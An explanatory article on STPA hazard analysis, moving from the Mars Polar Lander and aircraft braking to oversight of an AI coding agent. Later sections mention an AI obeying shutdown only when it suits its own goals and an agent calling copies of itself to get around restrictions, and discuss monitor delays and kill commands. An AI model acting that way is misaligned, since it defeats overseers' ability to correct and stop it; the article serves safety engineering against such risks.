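# Deriving AI risk mitigations from system-level and controller constraints in STPA

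## What is STPA, and what does it mean by a constraint?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts write down the conditions the system has to meet, which they call constraints, and then look for ways the people, programs and organisations running the system could let it break them. People use STPA in fields such as aerospace, car-making, medicine and defence, and by 2025 researchers had begun to apply it to AI.

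STPA is a procedure built on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP in 2004. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* argued that the usual model of an accident, a chain of events in which one failure sets off the next, no longer suited the systems that engineers were building. The usual guide to STPA is a free handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In March 2025, the engineering standards body SAE International issued a formal standard, J3307, which sets out the terminology, the steps and the results that analysts must document. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), by Mark Vernacchia, who chaired the task force behind J3307, reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies took part over five years.

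### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older methods of hazard analysis, engineers list a system's components, ask how each could fail and how likely that is, and combine the answers into a figure for the whole system. This works well for pumps and valves, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. It works less well for software, which does not wear out. A program carries out its instructions every time, so problems arise when those instructions are wrong for the situation.

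The Mars Polar Lander is a standard example. NASA lost it on 3 December 1999 as it descended near the Martian south pole. The lander was supposed to slow down with a parachute and then with twelve small engines. The flight software had to shut off the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs detected contact with the ground, but the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above the surface. Mechanical tests had shown this, but the software designers did not know about it.

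The software was supposed to ignore touchdown signals until the lander had descended to 40 metres. It began reading the sensors well before that, because the engineers wanted to keep the processor's load even. It almost certainly picked up a false signal as the legs unfolded, and it stored the result. At 40 metres the stored value was still "landed", so the engines shut down and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

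This account is a reconstruction, since the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives early engine shutdown as the most probable cause, though the board could not rule out others.

Leveson says that no component failed. In her account, the components met their specified requirements, and the errors were in the design of the system, including how its functions had been traced to individual components. The JPL board wrote that the software was "not properly implemented". Both descriptions can be right, because there were two sets of requirements. The system-level requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but engineers left this out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification. The software therefore met its own specification but not the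 system-level requirement.

Engineers had already identified the danger using older methods. Before the landing, a team at JPL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a bad outcome to the failures that could produce it. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but after reading a description of the software and its testing, the team had no concerns. They lacked an account of how a known quirk of the sensors, a reasonable decision about processor load and a missing sentence would combine.

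After the loss, the board recommended more fault trees and similar techniques. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson objected that engineers had developed these techniques for hardware that wears out at random, and that the techniques do little against design errors, the only kind software has.

### The control loop

If a system can fail even when all its parts work, analysts need a way to describe how the parts act on each other. STAMP describes these interactions as control loops, like the one between a thermostat and a heater.

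A controller is a person, organisation, program or AI model that issues commands to keep something, called the controlled process, within limits. The handbook calls these commands "control actions". The controller receives feedback about the state of the process and uses it to build a process model, which is what the controller, in the handbook's word, "believes" about that state. For simple software, this belief is only a stored value. A set of decision rules, called the control algorithm, then selects the next command based on the process model.

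On the Mars Polar Lander, the flight software was the controller and the descent engines were the controlled process. The command was to shut down the engines, and the feedback came from the legs. The process model was the stored touchdown value, which was wrong from the moment the legs unfolded. The software followed its rules when it cut the engines based on that value.

Real systems have many loops, arranged in layers. On an airliner, air traffic controllers instruct the flight crew, the crew sets an automatic brake unit, and the brake unit operates the wheel brakes. The brake unit is therefore both a controller of the brakes and a controlled process for the crew. Analysts draw these loops in a diagram called a control structure, with authority running from top to bottom. An arrow in the diagram means only that one part of the system can send commands to another. Leveson and Thomas stress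 that it does not mean the commands will arrive or be obeyed.

### The four steps

The handbook's main example is that automatic brake unit, which should brake the aircraft on landing without further instruction if the crew has armed it.

The first step in STPA is to decide what the analysis should prevent. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injuries to passengers when their aircraft hits something on the ground. Losses can also be non-physical, such as a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions, such as the aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Hazards are defined separately from losses because designers can influence how the aircraft stops but not what stands beside the runway. Stopping too late counts as a hazard even if the aircraft rolls onto empty grass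 and hurts nobody, because the analysts assume that something is in the way, without estimating how likely that is.

Step one produces a list of losses, a short list of hazards (seven to ten at most, as a rule of thumb) and the constraints that follow from the hazards. In a large analysis, it can help to break a hazard into sub-hazards, such as "the aircraft slows down too little after landing".

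In step two the analysts draw the control structure. They also record each controller's responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and where that information comes from. For example, the brake unit has to brake on landing, so it needs feedback that the aircraft has landed, such as a signal from switches that detect weight on the wheels. The analysts sometimes find gaps at this point, such as a controller that has a responsibility but doesn't get the feedback it needs to carry it out.

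In step three, analysts examine each command in the diagram. A control action is unsafe if, in a stated context, giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or applying it for the wrong duration leads to a hazard. For example, the brake unit is armed but does not apply the brakes while the aircraft is rolling after touchdown. Analysts must state the context because the same braking command is right on landing and dangerous during take-off. They include an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, such as a crew who could brake by hand, because in the worst case the safeguard also fails. The output is a table of unsafe control actions, each linked to the hazards it can cause.

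In step four, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe command would fail to take effect. On a wet runway, for example, the wheels may skim over the water and turn too slowly, so the brake unit does not register the touchdown and does not brake. Its process model is wrong because it still has the aircraft in the air, which is the reverse of the Mars error. In another scenario, the unit sends the right command, but the hydraulic pressure is too low for the brakes to respond.

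Leveson and Thomas warn against shortening such explanations to single causes like "sensor failure", because a list of single causes hides how several of them act together. Step four produces a set of scenarios, which the analysts use to derive further requirements, design changes and tests.

A team can begin STPA with a rough sketch of a system that does not exist yet, and return to earlier steps as the design becomes more detailed.

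### Constraints and mitigations

Three of STPA's four steps introduce new kinds of constraint. In step two, analysts instead divide the existing constraints into duties for particular controllers.

| Kind of constraint | Step | What analysts derive it from |
|---|---|---|
| System-level constraint | 1 | A hazard |
| Process constraint | 1, if the analysts use sub-hazards | A sub-hazard |
| Controller constraint | 3 | An unsafe control action |
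| Scenario constraint | 4 | A loss scenario |

The handbook has no fixed term for the conditions that come out of step four, so "scenario constraint" is used here. All the kinds of constraint relate to mitigations in the same way, and the rest of the method depends on distinguishing constraints from mitigations.

A constraint is a condition that must be true. A mitigation is one way of making it true, through a design feature, a procedure or a limit on use. For example, one constraint is that an aircraft must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time after landing. The constraint doesn't specify how, so a designer can use wheel brakes, reverse thrust or both as mitigations.

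The Mars Polar Lander needed a constraint such as "the engines must not shut down before touchdown". Engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, found the fault when a test engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, let go of it, and later saw the engines cut out anyway. They added a line of code to reset the stored touchdown signal. A different mitigation, not reading the sensors until 40 metres, would have satisfied the same constraint, because the false signals had died away by then.

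Leveson and Thomas hold back the solution at first because naming one too early can lead a team to overlook better ones. The lander case suggests another reason. The requirement "Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres" (later 40) specified a particular solution without mentioning the false signals it was meant to guard against. When it was left out of the software specification, nothing in the remaining text showed what protection had been lost.

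Conditions are easiest to confuse with ways of meeting them at step four, which identifies loss scenarios. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) pairs what can go wrong with what must be done about it, matching hazards with system constraints and unsafe control actions with controller constraints. But it matches loss scenarios with a single box of requirements, design recommendations, procedures, test cases and audits, which mixes conditions with ways of meeting them.

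### Why AI fits the frame

Developers train an AI model rather than write out its behaviour line by line, so there is often no detailed specification to judge failure against. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. An analyst can still use STPA in such cases, because the method covers any command that would be unsafe in some context, even if nothing has malfunctioned.

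An AI model can be the controller in a control loop, when it makes decisions and acts on something else, or the controlled process, when people monitor it and can step in. Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to handle when people control AI, because people and AI operate at different speeds.

Their analysis covers only one simple loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI already in operation. They leave open whether the approach would hold for systems far more capable than people. In one of their scenarios, which has no counterpart in the brake unit, an AI has goals its designers did not intend and obeys commands, including the command to shut down, only when doing so does not interfere with those goals.

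## How does a hazard become a constraint on the system and the process it controls?

In STPA, analysts get their first constraints by turning hazards around. Leveson and Thomas use matching templates for the two, which makes them easy to compare:

| | System | Condition | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard H-1 | Aircraft | come closer than the separation rules allow | L-1, L-2, L-4, L-5 |
| System-level constraint SC-1 | Aircraft | must keep the required distance from other aircraft and objects | H-1 |

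A hazard has three parts: the system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses that could follow. For H-1, the losses are injury or death, damage to the aircraft, a failed mission and dissatisfied customers. The constraint keeps the same system, replaces the unsafe condition with one to enforce, and links back to the hazard. A hazard may need several constraints, each of which can also cover other hazards.

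Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to "simply invert the condition", but their own example also required someone to decide what the aircraft must stay away from. H-1 leaves this open, while SC-1 specifies other aircraft and objects.

Inverting hazards one at a time can also produce constraints that conflict. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors. One hazard is that the doors open when the train is not lined up with a platform. Another is that passengers cannot get out between stations in an emergency. Inverting both would require the doors to stay shut away from platforms and also to open there in an emergency, so Leveson's first constraint makes an exception for emergencies. She wants designers to find such conflicts early, while they still have options for resolving them.

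The doors also show why analysts start from the whole system, since they couldn't tell when a door should open by studying the door alone. A door in a building should open whenever someone tries to open it, because the building may be on fire, but a door on a moving train should not.

### If the hazard occurs anyway

The second form of system-level constraint begins "if the hazard occurs, then" and states what must happen to prevent or limit a loss. For example, if aircraft come too close, SC-3 requires detecting the violation and taking measures to prevent a collision. A chemical plant that must never release toxic gas also needs a way to detect a release and respond to it.

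This form also requires information about the hazard, since nobody can respond to a hazard they haven't noticed. SC-3 doesn't specify who should notice it. Analysts decide this in step two, when they divide the work among controllers.

### Sub-hazards and process constraints

Some hazards are too broad to design against directly. The handbook's H-4 is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. To break it down, analysts ask what they would need to control to prevent it, and the answer is the aircraft's deceleration, acceleration and steering. This gives ten sub-hazards, three of them about deceleration. The constraint numbers do not follow the hazard numbers:

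| Sub-hazard | Process constraint |
|---|---|
| H-4.1: The aircraft slows down too little after landing, after a rejected take-off or while taxiing | SC-6.1: It must slow down within a set time of landing or a rejected take-off, at a set minimum rate |
| H-4.2: Uneven braking turns the aircraft towards other objects | SC-6.2: Uneven braking must not cause loss of directional control or take the aircraft off the paved area |
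| H-4.3: The aircraft slows down after V1 during take-off | SC-6.3: Nothing may slow the aircraft after V1 during take-off |

V1 is the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon a take-off. SC-6.1 and SC-6.3 therefore require opposite behaviour on the same runway, depending on whether the crew abandoned the take-off in time.

Comparing the two columns helps to catch omissions. For example, H-4.1 covers taxiing, but SC-6.1 does not. This matters little in the handbook, which offers these constraints only as examples, but in a real project a condition left out of the constraint could end up missing from the design.

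In the handbook, the time and rate in SC-6.1 are "TBD" (to be determined). Leveson advises engineers to record the assumption behind any number they fill in. Without such a record, she writes, numbers tend to become "gospel". For example, TCAS, a collision avoidance system that most airliners carry, had to work for aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that each aircraft could fly at up to 600. With that assumption recorded, engineers can see that the figure needs to change if aircraft get faster.

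Leveson and Thomas suggest that beginners start with systems small enough to do without sub-hazards.

### Dividing the constraints among controllers

A process constraint describes how the aircraft must behave without assigning the job to anyone. In step two, analysts turn it into responsibilities. The handbook's list for wheel braking is as follows:

| Part of the system | Responsibility | Constraint |
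|---|---|---|
| Wheel brakes | R-1: Slow the wheels on command | SC-6.1 |
| Brake unit | R-2: Apply the brakes when the crew asks | SC-6.1 |
| Brake unit | R-3: Pulse the brakes in a skid | SC-6.2 |
| Brake unit | R-4: Brake automatically on landing or a rejected take-off | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-5: Decide when to brake | SC-6.1, SC-6.3 |
| Flight crew | R-6: Choose automatic, normal or manual braking | SC-6.1 |
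| Flight crew | R-7: Set up the brake unit | SC-6.1 |
| Flight crew | R-8: Monitor braking, and take over if the brake unit malfunctions | SC-6.1, SC-6.2 |

The responsibilities show which commands each controller needs. For example, to take over from a faulty brake unit (R-8), the crew must be able to disarm it and brake by hand.

The feedback follows from the information each controller needs to do its job. For R-8, the crew has to know when the brake unit is faulty, so the unit needs to report its faults. For R-3, the brake unit has to detect that the aircraft is skidding, which it can work out from wheel speeds and motion sensors. For R-4, it has to detect that the crew has rejected the take-off, which it can infer from the angle of the throttle lever.

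Reading the table from right to left shows which controllers each constraint depends on. SC-6.3, the ban on slowing down after V1, appears only beside R-5, so in this list only the flight crew is responsible for it. Yet R-4 lets the brake unit act on its own in a rejected take-off, and the unit could wrongly classify a normal take-off as a rejected one. STPA's third step would identify this danger, but an analyst who noticed it at this stage could already give the brake unit its own responsibility for SC-6.3.

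### Why the constraint names no solution

SC-3 requires a way to prevent collisions but does not name a device. Leveson and Thomas use the obvious one, a collision avoidance system, as their example of what to leave out.

A constraint that names a device too soon can exclude better options. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an early study of crewed space exploration in which one of the hazards was a nuclear reactor overheating on a planet's surface. The engineers considered a backup power supply, but it was expensive and they gave it the lowest possible rating, because at best it would reduce the damage after an accident. Doing without nuclear power would cost less and remove the hazard altogether, but a constraint such as "the base must have backup power" would have committed the engineers to the backup supply.

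A solution can also introduce new hazards. TCAS might steer a pilot into the ground or contradict an air traffic controller. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and the controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. Both aircraft carried TCAS, so they would have met a constraint that merely required it, even though they violated SC-1, which is about the distance between aircraft.

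There is little experimental evidence on the harm of settling design decisions early. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) reports two controlled experiments in which people produced less original but more practical designs when researchers presented a list of wishes as requirements. The experiments tested the effect of how the wishes were labelled, not the effect of including a solution in a requirement. They also suggest that any constraint, however open, may narrow the range of ideas designers think of. A safety team might accept this narrowing in return for more practical designs.

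### The coding agent

The same steps apply when one of the controllers is an AI model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. They based their description of the company on public documents, laws and research.

The control structure has a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer, the coding agent and, at the bottom, the company's codebase. The oversight team can kill a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions or kill it. The agent is therefore a controlled process, but it is also a controller because it writes code and runs commands on the company's computers.

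Two losses matter most in their analysis: the loss of proprietary information, and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. One of their eight hazards, also labelled H-4, is that safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. They derive three constraints from it:

- **SC-4a:** Safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and level of autonomy.
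- **SC-4b:** If the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.
- **SC-4c:** If losses have already occurred, the system must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and keep it halted until someone has validated the safeguards.

SC-4a inverts the hazard, again with an adjustment. The words "or exceed" allow for safeguards stronger than the model requires, which would also fail to "match" it. SC-4b takes the "if the hazard occurs" form. SC-4c covers recovery after a loss, a third type of constraint that Carlucci and colleagues describe as informal.

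The paper's commands can be checked against SC-4b in the same way as the brake unit's. Suppose, going beyond the paper, that the oversight team must compare each new model with the existing safeguards and restrict the model if the safeguards fall short. The team can kill the agent or replace its output, but only the engineer can change the agent's permissions, and no command in the structure strengthens a safeguard. The team could therefore find a mismatch and be unable to carry out either response in SC-4b without going through someone else.

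Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in the safety frameworks and other documents that AI companies publish. The documents identify someone with the authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. As the researchers point out, companies may have assigned that authority without saying so publicly.

### What would show that safeguards match?

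It is hard to disagree with SC-4a, but hard to check whether a company satisfies it. Someone would have to measure what the model can do, how independently it works and how much the safeguards can handle. They would then need a rule for comparing the results.

Even the model's side of the comparison takes more than one number to describe. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measured how long its coding agent worked before stopping or being interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The research organisation METR estimated from its tests that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of that period, could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's figure measures how difficult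 the tasks are and its own measures how long the agent runs.

Working time also grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom. New users let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Autonomy can therefore grow beyond what the safeguards cover even if the model stays the same. Safeguards designed only for the freedom people currently allow could also be inadequate for what the model can do, and SC-4a requires them to cover both.

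For safeguards, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes pairing two kinds of measure. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for risk, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator is a measurable target for how well a mitigation works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the link between them as an "if-then" rule. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold too.

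With invented numbers, such a rule for the coding agent might require monitoring to catch at least 95% of the harmful changes that testers plant in the agent's work if the agent can complete tasks that take an engineer a full day. A company could test that, but it would still have to justify the 95%. Campos and colleagues start from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that society or developers are willing to accept. STPA cannot supply one, because it identifies hazards without estimating how likely they are. The word "match" in SC-4a therefore depends on an unstated decision about acceptable risk, which someone has to make outside the analysis.

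OpenAI faced a case of this kind in 2026. Its published policy has a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), the policy commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at that level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This resembles SC-4b but is weaker in one respect: as worded, the halt could end once OpenAI had specified the safeguards, whereas SC-4b requires the safeguards to be in place or the model to be restricted.

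In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded in both ways that SC-4b allows, by tightening security and monitoring and by keeping a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met the new requirements. Acting before it was sure amounted to a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends building such margins into the thresholds because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

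Some of OpenAI's new requirements are easy to measure. For example, monitoring must cover all use of Astra with tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. But SC-4a depends on whether the monitors would recognise a harmful action by a model as capable as Astra, which coverage and alert time do not measure.

Any measurement also goes out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a new model can suddenly create a gap if the monitoring was calibrated for the old one. A gap can also grow slowly, as exceptions to permissions accumulate and reviewers face more code with no more time to read it. To satisfy "at all times", a company would have to repeat the comparison with every new model, and regularly in between.

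Whether SC-4a has to be testable is debatable. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, describes system-level constraints as "not intended to be verifiable requirements". They set the goal, and analysts derive testable constraints from it in later steps. Leveson is stricter about the more detailed levels. One refined constraint for TCAS was that reversals of its advice must be "extremely rare", which she calls "vague and untestable" because she could find no definition of "extremely rare". The two positions are compatible, since SC-4a can stay broad as long as the constraints beneath it are precise enough to test.

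Another of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints, SC-6a, comes closer to that by requiring the delay in detecting and stopping an action to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity". Taken literally, this compares a time with a speed. A workable version would require overseers to be able to notice and stop a dangerous action in less time than the agent needs to complete it, and both times can be measured.

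## How does an unsafe action become a constraint on a controller?

SC-4a and SC-6a apply to a whole AI company without specifying what any particular person or program must do. In STPA's third step, analysts look for commands that could cause a hazard and turn each one into a controller constraint, which specifies what one controller must or must not do.

### The parts of an unsafe control action

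Leveson and Thomas write every unsafe control action (UCA) with the same five parts. In UCA-2, for example, the automatic brake unit (the source) provides (the type) the "brake" command during a normal take-off (the context). The fifth part links the action to a hazard, here H-4.3, slowing down after V1.

Most of the effort in writing an unsafe control action (UCA) goes into the context, which must describe the actual conditions when the controller acts. "The brake unit brakes, resulting in a collision" is faulty because it gives an outcome but not the circumstances. "The brake unit brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is also faulty, because a mistaken belief is a cause of the unsafe action, and causes belong in step four.

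### From four types to constraints

To get a controller constraint, analysts invert the UCA. The four types lead to differently worded constraints:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Controller constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The armed brake unit does not brake during the landing roll | C-1: It **must** brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Given | UCA-2: It brakes during a normal take-off | C-2: It **must not** brake during a normal take-off |
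| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: It brakes too late, more than TBD seconds after touchdown | C-3: It must brake **within** TBD seconds of touchdown |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to a set taxi speed | C-4: It must not stop braking **before** the aircraft reaches that speed |

The fourth type covers commands that end too soon, such as the braking in C-4, and commands that last too long. For the latter, Thomas's introductory slides give a template in which the controller must stop the command within a set time of some event.

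A constraint written by inverting a UCA can still be ambiguous. C-1, for example, could mean that the unit must brake throughout the landing roll, or only at some point during it. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024) had to choose between these readings when they wrote the rules in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* for turning UCAs into logical formulas. A program called a model checker can then test whether a model of the controller's behaviour satisfies the formulas.

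The formula for a constraint like C-2 is simple:

G(context → ¬command)

G means "at every step", so the controller does not send the command whenever the context holds. For a constraint like C-1, the strict reading requires the controller to send the command at every step while the context holds. But a command sent at every step can't be late or end too soon, so this reading also covers C-3 and C-4. Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore chose a looser reading, under which the controller must send the command at least once before the context ends. Their formula for lateness is stricter than C-3, since it requires the command at the first step of the context, with no grace period.

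### Listing the contexts

Analysts originally found UCAs by thinking through the four types, and had little way of knowing whether they had missed a context. Thomas (2013) proposed a more systematic method in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. He writes each UCA as (SC, T, CA, Co), where SC is the source controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context, and links it separately to a hazard. T is either "provided" or "not provided", and analysts consider timing separately.

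Thomas then breaks the context into variables, drawn from the hazards, and their possible values. His example is a train's door controller, with much the same hazards as Leveson's train doors. His H-2, opening the doors while the train is moving or outside a station, gives two variables: whether the train is moving and where it is. H-3, trapping people in an emergency, adds a third.

Three variables with two values each give eight contexts. Some of these can share a row because the train's position makes no difference to the answer. The table below leaves out a further variable that Thomas uses, whether someone is in the doorway:

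| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Is opening the doors hazardous? | Is not opening them hazardous? | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes (H-2) | No | Must not open |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | No | Yes (H-3) | Must open |
| Moving | No | Either | Yes (H-2) | No | Must not open |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes (H-2) | Yes (H-3) | **Conflict** |

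The first row has no constraint because delaying passengers isn't one of Thomas's hazards. If it were, the doors would have to open there too.

A program can list the combinations of values, but engineers usually have to decide which ones are hazardous, because there is no complete model of the system early in a project. They also have to choose the variables and values, and a poor choice can leave out a context. For example, if the only values for a door are "open" and "closed", the analysis misses the case where it is partly open.

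The tables grow quickly. A more detailed version of the door example uses ten sensor readings with two values each, which makes 1,024 combinations. Thomas keeps the first table small by using broad variables, such as "emergency" for anything that requires evacuation. Software can generate the detailed table from the broad one once engineers specify how the sensor readings relate to the broad variables.

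The contexts also show which variables a controller's process model must include. If the doors must stay shut while the train is moving, the door controller's process model has to include whether the train is moving. Analysts can check an existing design by looking for variables that appear in the table but not in the process model.

### When neither choice is safe

Two constraints conflict in the last row of the table. Leveson's exception for emergencies covers a train stopped between stations, but not a moving one. Opening the doors of a moving train may let people fall out, but keeping them shut may trap people with a fire.

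Thomas expresses the check in logic. For a given command and context, HP means that providing the command causes a hazard, HNP means that not providing it causes one, and R means that the controller is required to provide it. Safe behaviour has to satisfy two rules:

- HP ⇒ ¬R (if providing the command is hazardous, the controller must not provide it)
- HNP ⇒ R (if not providing it is hazardous, the controller must provide it)

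When HP and HNP are both true, no value of R satisfies both rules, and a program can flag the context. Resolving the conflict usually requires changing the design. For the train, Thomas suggests letting passengers escape into neighbouring carriages while the brakes stop the train.

His own tables show how easily a conflict can be missed. He notes that opening the doors of a moving train in an emergency is a conflict, but his table for *not* opening them marks keeping them closed as safe whenever the train is moving. This makes sense only if passengers have another way out. Because the table already assumes that solution, the automatic check would find no conflict, so analysts need to complete both columns before they assume a solution.

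Some conflicts are harder to remove through design. Thomas also analysed a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power plant. If a tube in the generator bursts, operators should close the valve to keep radioactive coolant out of the rest of the plant. But closing it also removes one way of cooling the reactor, which is dangerous if the backup cooling is inadequate. Thomas suggests that it may then be better to leave the valve open and accept some contamination, but he says experts on such plants should review that assumption.

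### Are the four types complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". The two values of T in Thomas's formal version suggest why. A controller either gives a command in a certain context or doesn't, and if it does, the remaining questions are when, for how long and in what form. The handbook puts form under the second type, giving an unsafe command, which includes braking too weakly (UCA-5) or unevenly (UCA-6) during the landing roll.

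Early uses of STPA did not list commands applied for too long as a type of unsafe action. Thomas reports that this category was added in 2011, after his procedure revealed unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed. The addition filled a gap in the prompts that analysts worked from, although the logical division into "given" and "not given" already covered every case.

Even with a complete list of types, analysts can miss unsafe actions by overlooking a command, a context or a cell in the table. Carlucci and colleagues include the oversight team killing the agent too late, but not replacing the agent's output with that of a more trusted model too late, such as after someone has used dangerous output. They also leave the duration column empty for all seven commands in their analysis. That is reasonable for killing a copy of the agent, which happens at a single moment, but the team could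 stop replacing the agent's output too soon.

The claim also applies only to what controllers command. A faulty hydraulic valve can apply an aircraft's brakes during take-off even though the brake unit has sent no command. STPA covers this case in step four.

Several controllers can also create a hazard together. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extended STPA to look for unsafe combinations of commands, such as those arising when controllers' authority overlaps or leaves a gap. When applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Authority also overlaps in the coding agent's control structure, where both the engineer and the oversight team can kill the agent and each might wait for the other to act.

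### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues highlight one unsafe action by the oversight team:

**UCA-4.3a:** The team gives the kill command too late, after the AI system has already produced dangerous or harmful outputs.

This wording describes an outcome, the mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn against. It resembles UCA-3, in which the brake unit brakes too late after touchdown, but touchdown is the brake unit's signal to act. By the time harmful output appears, the oversight team has already missed its chance to prevent it.

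Inverting the UCA gives the constraint "The team must give the kill command before the agent produces harmful output." This is a sensible goal, but the team can't use it to decide when to act, because the harmful output hasn't happened yet. A more literal inversion, "must not give the kill command after harmful output," is worse because it would forbid a late stop that could still prevent further harm.

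Thomas deals with a similar case, in which a space station's robotic arm captures a spacecraft "too early". He replaces this with "while its thrusters are on", which engineers can design for. UCA-4.3a needs the same treatment. The following version is an illustration and does not come from the paper:

**UCA-4.3a, rewritten:** The oversight team issues the stop command more than T minutes after a session first meets a defined stop criterion.

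**CC-1:** The oversight team must issue the stop command within T minutes of a session first meeting a defined stop criterion.

A session here is one continuous run of the agent. A stop criterion is a recognisable event that the company has agreed in advance is serious enough to end a session. One possible criterion is the agent calling another copy of itself to get around a restriction. Carlucci and colleagues say OpenAI's monitoring has flagged this behaviour.

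The time limit in CC-1 starts when the session first meets the criterion, whether or not anyone has noticed. If it started when the team received an alert, the team would comply with CC-1 even if the monitor never raised one. The word "first" prevents the deadline from moving each time the agent repeats the action.

T has to be shorter than the time the agent would need to cause the harm after meeting the criterion. If the harmful step takes only seconds, the criterion has to describe something earlier, such as obtaining a password that the task doesn't require. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute review delay in OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents. With that delay, a team relying on review alone could not meet a T of ten minutes.

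The rewritten version should also link to a different hazard, H-6, that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene, because a late stop command fits H-6 most closely. The paper's main text links UCA-4.3a to H-4 (the mismatch between safeguards and the model), and an appendix adds H-1 (excessive permissions) and H-2 (unverified output), but neither includes H-6. Linking to H-6 would connect CC-1 to SC-6a.

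CC-1 covers stopping too late, but the team could also stop the agent needlessly. Carlucci and colleagues treat it as unsafe to kill the agent when it is "operating normally" (UCA-4.2) and unsafe not to kill it when it is producing harmful output (UCA-4.1). An agent that writes dangerous code because it follows its instructions exactly could fit both descriptions. Using the stop criterion in both constraints removes this overlap, because the team must stop a session that meets the criterion and must not stop any other.

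A conflict would also remain if a session met the criterion while the agent was halfway through changing a live system. Stopping the session could leave the system broken, but letting it continue could allow the harm. Another of the paper's constraints, SC-8a, prohibits technical dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown at any point. CC-1 is therefore safe to follow only if the company also satisfies SC-8a.

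### When the controller is a person or an AI model

The controller in CC-1 is a team, but a company could give the same job to an AI monitor without rewording the constraint. In his slides, Thomas uses the same templates to produce requirements for automated controllers and procedures for human operators.

A procedure leaves some room for judgement. Leveson and Thomas note that pilots may disobey air traffic control when safety requires it, and an oversight team could also have a good reason to let a session continue. CC-1 as written doesn't allow this, so a company that wants to allow for judgement would have to write it into the stop criterion. But if the criterion is vague, such as "suspicious behaviour", two reviewers would start the clock at different times.

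With ordinary software, engineers can check a model of the program against the constraint before anyone uses the program. Petzold and von Hanxleden also generate a first version of the controller's behaviour from their formulas, once someone has resolved any conflicts. An AI model has no written set of decision rules to check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes enforcing constraints by controlling how information flows between the agent's tools.

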